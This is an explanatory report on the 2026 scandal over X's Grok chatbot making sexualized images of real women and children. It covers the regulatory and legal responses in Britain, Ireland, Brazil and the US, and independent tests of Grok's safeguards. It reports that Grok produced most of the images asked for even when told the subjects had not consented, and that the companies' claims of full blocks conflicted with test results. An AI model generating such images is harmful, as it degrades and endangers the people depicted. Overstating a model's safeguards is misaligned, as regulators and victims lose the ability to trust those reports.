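The earliest firmly dated article to describe the Princess of Wales's case is *Elon Musk's Grok must stop facilitating abuse*, published in the New Statesman on 8 January. In it, Clare McGlynn (2026), a law professor at Durham University who studies image-based sexual abuse, wrote that users asked Grok for images of the princess in a bikini, "which it duly did".

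Some undated news stories are probably a few days older. In *Kate Middleton targeted by AI-generated sexualised images created by X chatbot Grok*, Lee lists the princess among several public figures and writes that X's 4 January statement came out "on Sunday". IBTimes UK's *Princess Kate 'De-Clothed' By AI* draws on a BBC investigation, so the BBC may have been the first to report her case. None of these stories gives the date users made the images. All of them, including the Geo News story, report that Ofcom had already contacted X.

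### Ofcom and ministers in January

Ofcom contacted X on Monday, 5 January, and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting users in Britain. The regulator's statement from that day, quoted in *Ofcom makes 'urgent contact' with X* (Gilmour, 2026), refers to "undressed images of people and sexualised images of children" and names no victim. X and xAI replied by Friday.

Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, called the images "absolutely appalling". When X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers, she accused it of "monetizing abuse", according to Hodge's *U.K. regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* (2026). Keir Starmer, then prime minister, warned that X could lose the "right to self-regulate".

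Ministers also treated the decision as Ofcom's to make. Kendall said Ofcom would have the government's full support if it used its powers to have X blocked. Nick Anstead, who studies political communication at the London School of Economics, said ministers had spent days on television saying the matter was for Ofcom (Nolan, 2026, *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes*).

Ofcom opened its formal investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act of 2023, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Ofcom (2026) said it would examine whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, taken appropriate steps to keep people from seeing nonconsensual intimate images and CSAM, and removed illegal material swiftly once it knew about it. It would also check whether X kept children away from pornography.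 As in the EU's case, X could be in breach solely for failing to do a risk assessment.

The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Indonesian and Malaysian authorities blocked Grok themselves, but Ofcom needs a court order to block a platform, and it can seek one only in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance.

Kendall said the investigation "must not take months and months". On 14 January Starmer told Parliament he had been told that X was acting to comply fully with British law. X then announced its limits on editing pictures of real people. Ofcom welcomed the limits and continued investigating.

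### What British law covered

Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent, including a deepfake, was already a crime in Britain in January. McGlynn explains that "intimate" covers a person in underwear but not in a bikini, unless the user's prompts have produced a clearly sexual scene. If Grok only put the princess in a bikini, sharing the picture may well have been legal.

Creating such images was not yet illegal, though some coverage, including Gilmour's, said it was. Parliament had passed the offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but the government had not brought it into force. After the outcry, ministers promised to speed this up, and since 6 February it has been a crime to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. The offence does not apply to people who used Grok to make such images in early January.

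The government also said it would ban the supply of undressing tools by amending the Crime and Policing Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. McGlynn pointed out that it was not yet clear whether the ban would cover a general chatbot like Grok. The EU's later ban can cover such chatbots.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, worried that the Online Safety Act did not clearly cover generative AI. She was largely right. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate how the separate Grok service created illegal images, because the Act mainly regulates search engines and services where users encounter one another's content. If a man tags @Grok in a public thread and it posts an undressed picture of his colleague, X has duties under the Act. Those duties do not apply when he makes the same picture on a chatbot's own website, provided the chatbot neither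 searches the internet nor lets him share the result with its other users. The operator would have to check users' ages if the picture were pornographic, but age checks would do little to protect the colleague.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which did not face this limit, opened its own investigations into both X and xAI the same day. It is examining, among other things, whether the companies used people's personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images.

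### McGlynn's argument

McGlynn asked why Britain had to wait for "such a high-profile woman to be targeted" before the authorities acted, adding "as appears to be the case". Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. Images of naked women who had not consented had circulated on X "with impunity" for weeks.
2. During that time Ofcom only restated the existing law.
3. Users then had Grok make images of the Princess of Wales.
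4. After that, Ofcom contacted the company and began asking questions.
5. So it seems to have taken a famous victim to make the authorities act.

The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* repeated the argument and called the princess's case "the final straw". It was summarizing McGlynn, so it adds no independent evidence.

She is right that the abuse was not new. Users were already getting Grok to put women in bikinis in May 2025, and Bouchaud's sample shows that such pictures were common on X by the last week of December. But the huge increase began only on 31 December, and Ofcom wrote to X on Monday, 5 January. Because of New Year's Day and the weekend, Friday, 2 January, was the only working day in between. The timing therefore does not clearly show that Ofcom waited to act until the Princess of Wales was involved.

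The order of events is also less certain than McGlynn's account suggests. She gives no date for the images of the princess, and the news stories naming the princess came out after Ofcom had made contact, so those stories cannot have prompted it. Ofcom's staff might have seen the images on X beforehand, or journalists might have asked them about the princess before publishing, but neither is known to have happened.

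Even if the images did come first, Ofcom had other reasons to act that weekend, most obviously the reports about children. Parkin (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk's X under fire from Ofcom* on 5 January that the regulator's contact followed complaints about images of "minors in minimal clothing". The previous week, the @Grok account had posted that there were "lapses in safeguards". Sexual images of children are illegal, whereas Ofcom might have had no case over a bikini picture of an adult. Ofcom mentioned children and not the princess, but this is only weak evidence about its motives, since a regulator would be unlikely to name a victim or admit that her fame had mattered.

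Other factors may also have contributed to the formal investigation a week later. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) links it to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, which had said that Grok produced sexualized images of children as well as adults. By then Ofcom had also read X's reply, and Kendall and Starmer had publicly demanded action.

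Other governments had acted before Britain. Computing's *Ofcom contacts X over reports Grok AI generates sexualised images of children* mentioned that France, India and Malaysia were already looking into the matter. French ministers had gone to prosecutors on Friday 2 January, the day of India's notice, and Malaysia's regulator had written to X on the 3rd. India's ministry acted after complaints about women in general, which shows that a government could respond to this abuse without a famous victim. This also lends McGlynn a little support, because if India could write to X on the Friday, Ofcom could have done so too.

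McGlynn notes that Grok's video tool produced nude videos of Taylor Swift when xAI launched it in the summer of 2025, but she mentions no action by Ofcom in response, which suggests that a victim's fame alone was not enough to make Ofcom act. By January there were more images, more press coverage and reports about children. The princess's case probably drew more attention to a scandal that was already growing quickly, and it may have added to the pressure on Ofcom, but the dates do not support the idea that Ofcom would have stayed silent without it.

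McGlynn's criticism of British regulation applies to other women as well as the princess. Ofcom cannot act on individual complaints, so a woman who finds a sexualized picture of herself on X can report it to X but cannot ask the regulator to have it removed. McGlynn wrote that many such pictures were still on the site after women had reported them. A group of peers led by Charlotte Owen had proposed making platforms remove them within 48 hours or face a large fine, but the government had so far rejected the proposal. X's risk assessment was not public, so nobody outside the company could check whether X had considered what Grok might do.

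### Other prominent targets

Japan's response suggests that famous victims were not what moved governments to act. An X user asked Grok to put Princess Kako, a member of the imperial family, in a "tiny bikini", using a photograph from a New Year's gathering on 2 January, according to MustShareNews' *Viral Grok lewding trend causes outrage in Japan*. The Cabinet Office approached X a week after the gathering, four days later than Ofcom, and its request carried no penalty.

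Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, was another target. Swedish political leaders condemned the images, according to a Reuters survey of government reactions published by Carrier Management. Sweden is not known to have taken any measure of its own against X. That may be due more to EU law than to indifference, since the European Commission leads enforcement of the EU's rules for the largest platforms. The Commission opened its investigation on 26 January, but by then it had many reasons besides the images of Busch.

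Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, wrote on X that Grok was "undressing photos of me as a child". Lee reports that screenshots of the images remained on the site after she asked Grok to remove them. St. Clair sued xAI in New York on 15 January.

Jess Asato, a Labour member of parliament who had campaigned against AI-made pornography, also went to court. She was suing xAI for invasion of privacy over fake bikini images, ABC News reported in June in *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026). By late July she was asking the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026). Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) adds that her claim includes an abusive video and that she wants xAI to delete the images. The case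 was still going on at the end of October.

St. Clair and Asato could get journalists to report what had happened to them, which most women in these pictures cannot do, but they still had to bring their own lawsuits to seek a remedy.

### The investigation in late 2026

Ofcom sent X legally binding demands for information in the week after it opened the investigation. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced an audit on 17 February in which its researchers would test X and Grok during February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled.

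Kendall had said in January that the investigation must not take months, but by October it was still open and Ofcom had made no findings against X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that on 14 October the regulator narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including nonconsensual intimate images and CSAM, to make faster progress. It set aside the part about protecting children from pornography. Ofcom had found that users who had not proved they were adults could see some pornographic posts behind X's age barrier, and X fixed this when Ofcom raised it.

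If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before deciding on a fine. Ofcom said in October that it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

On the same day, Ofcom warned X about illegal hate and terrorist content. In May, it had accepted X's commitments to review users' reports of such content faster and to withhold in Britain accounts run by banned terrorist organizations, if users report them for illegal terrorist posts (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom confirmed at the time that these commitments were separate from the Grok investigation (Figueiredo, 2026). X's first quarterly report showed that it had met its speed targets, but Ofcom still had serious concerns about how well it dealt with the content.

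Ofcom (2026) covered the reports about Grok and a problem with X's age barrier in a single update, which makes the two easy to confuse. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that the regulator had disclosed "new restrictions on the Grok AI chatbot". But the change Ofcom described was to X's age barrier, and it said the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

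In September, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies they had only weeks left to introduce newly required measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

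## Who is responsible for an image that a user requests and Grok makes

When @Grok posts a sexualized picture of a woman on X, a user has typed the request, xAI's model has made the picture and X has published it. In January 2026, X's Brazilian subsidiary said others were responsible, an Irish minister said users were mainly responsible, and Brazil's authorities said X was. Who is responsible matters because immunity rules usually protect a company from liability for what other people post, but not for what it makes itself.

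### X's two defences in Brazil

Dias describes letters in which X Brasil told the Brazilian authorities that the @Grok profile was like "any other user account on the platform" and had to follow the same rules. X Brasil also argued that xAI ran the account, and that X Brasil was legally separate from both xAI and X Corp., the American company that runs the social network in Brazil.

Under X's rules, an ordinary user would have lost their account after the first explicit fake, but X did not suspend @Grok. This makes it awkward to argue that @Grok is a user and that X merely hosts its pictures as user content.

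X Brasil itself later distinguished @Grok from ordinary users in its *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), the compliance plan it gave Brazil's electoral court in August. X Brasil explained that users can label their own posts as AI-made, but that this does not apply to @Grok because everything the account generates is automated.

The separate-company defence is stronger. X Brasil says it has no technical or legal means to intervene in X or Grok, and it probably has no engineers who could change either. Companies in the same group are normally responsible only for their own debts. But if the authorities accepted the defence, they could send orders only to a local company that would say it could not carry them out.

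In their joint recommendation, MPF, Senacon and ANPD cited Article 11 of the Marco Civil, Brazil's main internet law. It requires foreign companies to respect Brazilian law and privacy rights if they offer a service to the Brazilian public or if a company in their group has an establishment in Brazil, and X met both conditions.

Brazil's Supreme Court had also rejected a similar defence from X in 2024, after Musk refused its order to suspend accounts. The court held companies in the same group jointly liable and used money from the bank accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet business, to pay X's fines. Mariana Valente, who teaches law at the University of St. Gallen, told Dias that Brazilian courts had long rejected the argument.

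X Brasil's August plan weakens the defence further. In it, X Brasil said it would work with the companies that run X and with Grok's developer to follow the election rules, and it promised temporary limits on Grok's pictures of candidates. A demand sent to X Brasil could evidently reach people who could change Grok.

### The Irish minister's view

Patrick O'Donovan, Ireland's minister for media and communications, was asked on 8 January why ministers still used a site that was generating child sexual abuse images. He replied that "it's people using the app that's making the images", according to The Journal's *Media Minister criticised for arguing X is not responsible*. The Irish Examiner's *Minister claims users, not X, responsible for generating explicit images with Grok* said this broke with his government colleagues. Micheál Martin, the prime minister, said that existing laws on abuse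 material and intimate images "can also apply to the platforms", RTÉ reported.

O'Donovan complained the following week, with some justification, that people had taken his words out of context. The Journal's *Media Minister claims his comments about X and Grok* quotes him as saying in the same interview that individuals were responsible "in the first instance", but that Grok, the regulator and the state had responsibilities too. When reporters then asked whether X was partly responsible, he said it would be inappropriate for him to tell the regulator what to do.

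It makes sense to start with the user, who chooses the woman and what Grok should do to her. He is also the only one who means to humiliate her in particular. Criminal law usually requires intent, which is easier to prove against him than against a company that doesn't know who she is. Irish police said in January that they were carrying out 200 investigations into alleged child sexual abuse images generated by Grok.

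But the company can still be responsible when the user is guilty. Pádraig O'Sullivan, a member of parliament who supports the government, compared O'Donovan's position to dealing only with drivers and not investing in safer roads and cars. Grok also automates much more of the work than an ordinary image editor does. Someone who fakes a nude in Photoshop has to find a body, fit the face to it and match the lighting, while a Grok user only has to type a few words.

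Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that platform rules traditionally assume the company provides capabilities, such as hosting and search, while users create the content. That division no longer holds when the platform's own model creates the content. Deleting pictures and suspending users respond to images that already exist, but leave Grok able to make more. The article favours judging such a tool as regulators judge a dangerous product, by the harm its maker could foresee and prevent.

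In Dublin, X took a position between O'Donovan's and his critics'. Niamh Smyth, the junior minister for AI, met company officials on 16 January. She said they accepted responsibility for spreading illegal material on X through Grok, but not for the content Grok created, according to The Irish Times' *‘Concerns remain’ around Grok despite X’s assurances, says Minister* (2026). The officials accepted more responsibility than X Brasil had in its letters. One likely reason is that X's Irish company provides the platform to users in the EU, so it could hardly claim to have no control over what appeared there.

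In Ireland, Coco's Law, in force since 2020, prohibits sharing an intimate image without consent, including an AI-made picture of someone in underwear, but it does not appear to prohibit generating one. X had therefore accepted responsibility for sharing such images, which is clearly illegal, but denied it for generating them, which may not be. O'Donovan acknowledged the possible gap in the law and said the government would discuss it with the justice minister.

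### Brazil's co-author argument

Brazil's MPF, Senacon and ANPD argued that X is a "co-author" of these images and not just an intermediary, because the user enters the request but X's AI tool makes the image. They considered it "highly questionable" that X could claim immunity for them.

They described X as the creator of the tool, but xAI had developed it, which is the weak point in their argument. On a strict reading, xAI would be the co-author and X would again be the host.

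The authorities also argued that, regardless of who built Grok, X is a supplier under Brazil's consumer code because it offers Grok as part of its service and controls how posts circulate. Suppliers must prevent harm, and Articles 12 and 14 can make them liable even without fault.

Yasmin Curzi, a legal researcher at the University of Virginia, told Dias that X had built Grok into its platform and promoted it, and that both companies profited. Valente would normally separate the company that creates an image from the one that distributes it, but here both belonged to the same group. "You can't even say it's third-party content, because Grok is co-creating," she said.

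If X is a co-author of an image that Grok makes at a user's request, it is responsible from the moment @Grok posts the image. A host is generally responsible only after the woman in the image complains or a court finds that the company failed on a large scale.

### ANPD's Technical Note 1/2026

The technical note by ANPD's inspectors largely avoids the question of authorship. It asks who processed the woman's personal data, and whether the law allowed it. The reasoning runs as follows:

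1. **The picture is personal data.** An AI-made image counts as personal data whenever it refers to an identified or identifiable person, even if it shows something that never happened.
2. **Making the picture is data processing.** The data protection law therefore applies as soon as Grok generates the image, before anyone shares it.
3. **The picture is sensitive data if making it involves biometric data.** A company can process sensitive data only on the grounds listed in Article 11 of the law, which are narrower than those for ordinary data.
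4. **No legal ground permits it.** The inspectors found nothing in Article 11 that would allow Grok to make these sexualized images.
5. **The purpose has changed.** A woman who posts a holiday photograph does not post it as raw material for sexual content. The photograph may be public, but later uses still have to be compatible with her reason for sharing it.
6. **The platform must provide safeguards.** The user starts the process, but the harm is possible only because the model processes the photograph. X deliberately built this function into its service, so it is not neutral or passive.

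This reasoning also protects people who have never used X, since someone else can give Grok their photographs.

The inspectors also argued from good faith. X's rules banned nonconsensual sexual images, so people could reasonably expect X's own tool not to make them. X contradicted those rules by offering a tool that did. This argument is stronger for explicit images than for bikini pictures.

The inspectors also thought X might have underestimated the risks of a tool that could now alter photographs. In ANPD's earlier case about training data, X had said that its safety team considered the general security risks of Grok's data processing minimal, and the safeguards it described covered only text answers.

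### The objection about biometric data

The fourth step does not fully follow from the third. ANPD's inspectors wrote that a picture is sensitive data when making it involves biometric data, but they then treated the data as sensitive without explaining how Grok had used biometrics. Henrique Fabretti Moraes, a Brazilian privacy lawyer, raised the issue in the title of his IAPP article, "Are synthetic images now biometric data?"

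Brazil's data protection law lists biometric data as sensitive but does not define it. EU law defines it narrowly, as data from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural traits that allows or confirms their unique identification. A passport gate that measures a traveller's face and compares it with a stored image uses biometric data, but an ordinary photograph of the traveller is not biometric data just because people can recognize her.

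Grok can put a woman in a bikini without identifying her. Classing the data as biometric just because AI edited her face would stretch the term a long way. An app that brightened a wedding photograph would then be processing sensitive data about every guest, and its operator might need specific consent from all of them.

The accuracy of the face shows only that the woman is identifiable, which already makes the picture personal data under the first step. This would still be true if ANPD replied that Grok has to reproduce the face accurately for the picture to do harm.

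The objection matters more for other photo apps than for Grok. Even if the data are ordinary rather than sensitive, the company needs a legal ground for using them. It would probably rely on its "legitimate interests", a ground the law does not accept for sensitive data. It would then have to argue that its interest in offering image editing outweighs a woman's right not to have strangers undress her in a photograph. The change of purpose would also count against it. ANPD could therefore drop the argument that the data are biometric and still have a strong case against the sexualized images, without acting against the wedding app.

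### Article 19 and the Supreme Court's ruling

Article 19 of the Marco Civil originally made a platform liable for harm from other people's content only if it disobeyed a specific court order to remove it. WILMap's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in a Stanford database, notes that this protected platforms more than most systems, in which a complaint is enough. Article 21 made an exception for nude or sexual images, which a platform had to act on once the victim complained. Article 19 therefore mattered most for pictures that a court might not consider intimate, such as many of Grok's bikini images.

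Artigo 19 (2025), a free-expression group named after an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, explained that the debate about Article 19 of the Marco Civil concerned content that companies had hosted and distributed but not produced. This supports the co-author argument, because a company that helped produce an image does not fit that description.

On 26 June 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled, by eight votes to three, that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it gave fundamental rights too little protection. In one of the cases, a teacher had sued over an online community. A court ordered the platform to remove the community and pay her compensation, according to the Supreme Court's summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros* (2025). The platform appealed, arguing that it owed her nothing because it had obeyed the removal order.

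TRF6's *Informativo N. 074/2026* (2026), a federal court bulletin, reproduces the final version of the Supreme Court's rules. Three of them matter for Grok's images:

- For most illegal content, a platform is liable if it receives a complaint and does not remove the material. It can escape liability by showing that, after careful review, there was reasonable doubt about whether the content was illegal.
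- For offences against someone's honour, such as defamation, the old requirement of a court order remains.
- For a closed list of serious crimes, a platform has a duty of care and can be liable without a complaint. The list includes sexual crimes against children and psychological violence against women. The platform must have failed systemically, and one illegal post does not prove that.

Brazil's MPF, Senacon and ANPD also argued that even if X were only a host, the mass circulation of Grok's pictures could amount to a systemic failure in X's duty of care.

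X replied that the ruling was still open to appeal, and that the authorities were asking it to prove compliance with a duty the court might yet change. X was right that the ruling was open to appeal, since thirteen motions for clarification were pending. The court finished deciding them on 17 June 2026, when it also declared the ruling final. Trench Rossi Watanabe's *Brazilian Supreme Court refines its decision on application providers’ liability* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the court kept the ruling's main structure.

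The court made its ruling apply from 5 August 2025, months before the Grok scandal, but gave platforms 60 days from 18 June 2026 to carry out the obligations connected with the duty of care. X can therefore argue that it could not have breached those obligations in January 2026. It is unclear how a Brazilian court would reconcile the two dates in a lawsuit over the January images. The co-author argument does not depend on either date.

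The final rules also weaken X Brasil's defence that it is a separate company. They require a platform operating in Brazil to have a local company with full powers to answer the authorities, explain how moderation works, comply with court orders and pay fines. X Brasil must therefore answer for X even if it cannot change Grok's safeguards.

### Section 230 in the United States

X Corp. and xAI are American companies, so Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 may decide some lawsuits against them. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". A platform generally keeps this protection even if it ignores complaints, whereas India's Section 79 attaches conditions to immunity.

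An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. The user and the company can therefore both be providers of the same image, which is similar to Brazil's idea of a co-author.

American courts often ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a flatmate-finding website had no immunity for requiring users to answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation, because the questions themselves could break housing law. The site kept its immunity for an open comments box, where users decided what to write.

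xAI could compare Grok to the comments box, since users decide what to ask for. But a comments box displays what someone typed, while Grok turns "put her in a bikini" into a realistic body that the user did not supply. The sexualized part of the picture is the part Grok adds. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, have said that it does not cover what generative AI produces. Courts do not have to follow them, but the wording of the law supports their view.

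### Three versions of the same picture

If a man in Brazil uses a photograph of a colleague to make a sexualized picture of her, the legal position depends on where he makes the picture and who posts it on X.

If the man makes the image on Grok's website and keeps it to himself, Article 19 doesn't apply because nobody has posted anything. The main duty comes from data protection law, which in ANPD's view applies when Grok generates the image. That law exempts individuals acting for purely private purposes, so it binds the company but not him.

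ANPD's own evidence came from this kind of use. Its inspectors tested free web versions of Grok with photographs of an ANPD employee. But the authorities sent their recommendation to X Brasil, while xAI runs the separate website, so X's defence that it is a separate company from xAI is strongest here.

India's government has not settled whether a chatbot is an intermediary. Even if it is, xAI would struggle to meet Section 79's condition that it not modify the content. In the United States, Section 230 probably would not protect xAI either, because its own model made the picture. The colleague's bigger problem in an American court would be finding a suitable claim. Defamation, for example, requires someone to show the picture to others. She may also never learn that the picture exists.

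**@Grok posts it.** In this case, the man replies to the colleague's photograph on X and tags @Grok, which publishes the altered picture in the thread. Data protection law still applies to making the image, and the co-author argument would make X responsible for publishing it too. Removing the picture quickly would limit the harm, but X could not avoid liability that way if it were a co-author. In Ireland, Coco's Law could apply if the picture showed her in underwear, because someone has now shared it.

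xAI would have trouble claiming immunity in either India or the United States, since it made the picture and operates the account that posted it. X's position is better. In India, X could argue that it only hosted xAI's post and keep its Section 79 protection if it met the conditions, though MeitY held X responsible for Grok.

In the United States, X Corp. could argue that xAI is "another information content provider". American courts usually respect the legal separation between companies with the same owner, so this defence might succeed even though Brazilian courts reject it. The colleague would have to show that X itself helped create the picture, and she could point to how X built @Grok into its reply threads.

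If the man uses another company's undressing app and posts the picture from his own account, X did not make the picture, so the co-author argument fails and X's main duty is to deal with the post. O'Donovan's emphasis on the user fits this case best.

If the picture is a fake nude, Brazilian law requires X to remove it after the colleague complains. If it shows her in a bikini, a complaint may now be enough too, but X could argue that there was reasonable doubt about whether the picture was illegal. X could also argue that the picture offends only her honour, in which case she would still need a court order.

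Section 79 would protect X in India if it removed the picture in time, while Section 230 would protect it from most civil claims in the United States even if it ignored a request to remove the picture. But since May 2026, another American law, the Take It Down Act, has required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. The law's definition of an intimate image does not cover an ordinary bikini picture.

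The "Edit Image" button combined two of these situations, since the user made the picture on Grok's website and could then post it on X. In Brazil, xAI would be responsible for making the picture, and X for leaving it online after a complaint.

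## What X changed and what later tests found

X and xAI restricted Grok's image tools in four steps between 4 and 20 January. They later told the Amsterdam District Court that the first step, around 4 January, was to strengthen the filters against sexualized images of minors (*Interim Judgement*, 2026). X's public statement on 4 January was about removing posts and suspending accounts.

On Friday, 9 January, Grok began telling users that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". The limit was meant to let X identify users who had paid by card. Henry Ajder, a British deepfake expert, told Nolan (2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*) that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods. He said the limit would at best identify offenders after they had made the images. Ashley St. Clair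 said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified.

The limit also covered less than Grok's message suggested. TechSpot reported that the limit stopped only free users who asked @Grok for pictures in public replies. They could still edit images on X's desktop site or by pressing on a picture in X's phone app, and nothing changed in the separate Grok app.

On 14 January X announced two more rules, which Kapoor (2026) quotes in full in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. One barred the @Grok account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The other geoblocked the use of @Grok or the Grok chat inside X to generate images of real people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" in places where such images are illegal.

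Some coverage conflated the editing ban with the geoblock. Kurtenbach's (2026) Associated Press report, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, began by describing the editing ban as dependent on local law. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* states that the editing ban applied in every country and that only the geoblock depended on local law.

The last step was the broadest. Dias reports that X Brasil told the Brazilian authorities in a letter of 27 January that the company had blocked all users worldwide from generating nonconsensual images of real people with Grok on 20 January. The companies' lawyers gave the same date in the Dutch case in March. Few people outside the company seem to have known about the block. On 11 February the news agency AFP still wrote that it was unclear where X's January measures applied (TRT World, *Brazil orders X to block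 Grok's sexualised deepfakes immediately*).

The table shows which ways of reaching Grok each step covered, for images of adults.

| | 9 January | 14 January | 20 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| **@Grok account on X** | Paying users only | Editing ban everywhere, plus geoblock | Worldwide limit |
| **Grok chat inside X** | No change | Geoblock | Worldwide limit |
| **Grok website** | No change | No change | Worldwide limit |
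| **Grok phone app** | No change | No change | Not mentioned |

The Dutch judge noticed the gap in the last row and wrote that it was unclear why the companies' measures apparently left out the app.

### What a geoblock tied to local law leaves out

With its geoblock, X promised each country only the protection its law already required. The geoblock applied in Britain, according to TechSpot, but X did not publish a list of the other countries.

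Under the January geoblock, the Grok chat inside X should refuse to make a picture of a named actress in a bikini for a user in a country that prohibits such fakes, but could still make one for a user elsewhere. X also had to decide what each country's law prohibited, which is hard when lawyers disagree about whether a bikini picture is obscene or intimate.

X's geoblock depended on local law, so it helped least where governments, like Japan's, had asked X for more than their own laws clearly required. Japan would have had to pass a law to benefit, while a country that already had a suitable law could benefit without contacting X.

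On 26 March the Dutch court prohibited xAI from digitally undressing people who live in the Netherlands without their express consent, wherever the user is. Offlimits (2026), the nonprofit against online abuse that brought and won the case, argued that xAI can no longer offer the function anywhere, because Grok does not check where the people in photographs live. The order itself mentions only Dutch residents, but it is hard to see how xAI could protect them reliably without either finding out where everyone pictured lives or applying the limit to everyone.

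### ANPD's tests and the second website

ANPD's tests ran from 9 to 16 January and used photographs of a staff member and none of children. On grok.com, the inspectors first asked for nude pictures of a particular person without supplying a photograph. Grok generated the pictures but blurred them, prevented downloads and refused to remove the blur. But when the inspectors supplied real photographs, the tool showed the staff member in different clothes and in an intimate, sexualized scene.

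The inspectors took this as strong evidence against X, but ANPD names two websites, grok.com and grokimagine.ai, without specifying which one produced the sexualized pictures. xAI owns grok.com, but no available evidence shows that it owns grokimagine.ai. That site uses the name of xAI's image model, but the Dutch judgment lists the ways to reach Grok as the phone apps, grok.com and X. If the pictures came from grokimagine.ai, the test may not have measured xAI's safeguards.

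ANPD was probably right about Grok anyway, because journalists got similar results in the same week. On 15 January, the day after X announced its new rules, the Associated Press found that free users could still edit pictures through the "Edit Image" button and on Grok's own website and app. The AP could still generate images of people in bikinis from a free account in California. A day later, The Guardian reported that it had used Grok to turn photographs of clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and had posted the videos on X without any sign of moderation.

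All these tests ended before 20 January, so they cannot show whether the worldwide block worked. Digital Policy Alert reports that the later tests behind Brazil's February order indicated that sexualized content of children as well as adults was continuing, but no success rate is known for comparison with other tests.

### The two Reuters rounds

The best evidence on the worldwide block comes from Reuters, which tested Grok both before and after it. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain, six men and three women, gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions and often said that the person in the picture had not consented, although the reporters had in fact agreed to the experiment.

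The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* gives the results:

| | Requests | Sexualized images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14–16 January** | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| **27–28 January** | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The often-quoted figure of 29 out of 43 therefore covers only the second round. Dias applies it to both rounds and gives the number of reporters as six, which counts only the men.

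In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. When Grok did not produce the requested picture, it sometimes returned an error message or an image of somebody else. It described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time, which suggests that refusing them was technically possible.

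Reuters could not tell whether Grok complied with a smaller share of requests in the second round because of a change at xAI or by chance. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten, so the results are consistent with a modest improvement or with none. They are inconsistent with an effective worldwide block, since Grok complied with two in three requests in the second round, which began the day X Brasil told the Brazilian authorities about the block.

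The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok produced none. X's lawyers later described the 20 January measures as limiting images of real people in "revealing attire", which includes bikinis. That description weakens any argument by X that its safeguards were aimed mainly at nudity and explicit sex acts.

By the time Reuters published its results in early February, the @Grok account was posting far fewer sexualized images than before.

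### Evidence from March to November

Offlimits ran its own test on 9 March. Grok used one photograph of a real man to make a video that put him in a sexualized context, without checking whether he had agreed. In a letter dated 6 March, the companies' lawyers had "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still permitted nonconsensual intimate images.

The companies answered that Grok had refused when they repeated Offlimits' requests in the Grok chat inside X. Both results could be true, since an image generator can respond differently to the same request, and one video does not show how often the safeguards failed. The judge thought the video was enough to raise reasonable doubt. xAI had also argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalized for malicious users, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026).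 This argument was reasonable in itself but was hard to reconcile with the claim that making such images was now impossible.

The court set a penalty of €100,000 a day for each company that disobeyed, up to €10 million each. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, calls the ruling the first binding injunction by a European court against an AI image generator over nonconsensual sexualized content.

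Such images also continued to appear in public. The cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed date from February and March. In April, an NBC News review still found sexualized images and short videos of real women, some of them public figures, on X, according to NewsX's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Under Fire*.

In June, Wired found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that people could still open them that week. xAI removed the material Wired had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). An old image on a server does not prove that Grok would make the same image today. But a filter that would now refuse to make a fake nude does little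 for a woman if anyone can still open the old one. xAI had evidently not found these images itself.

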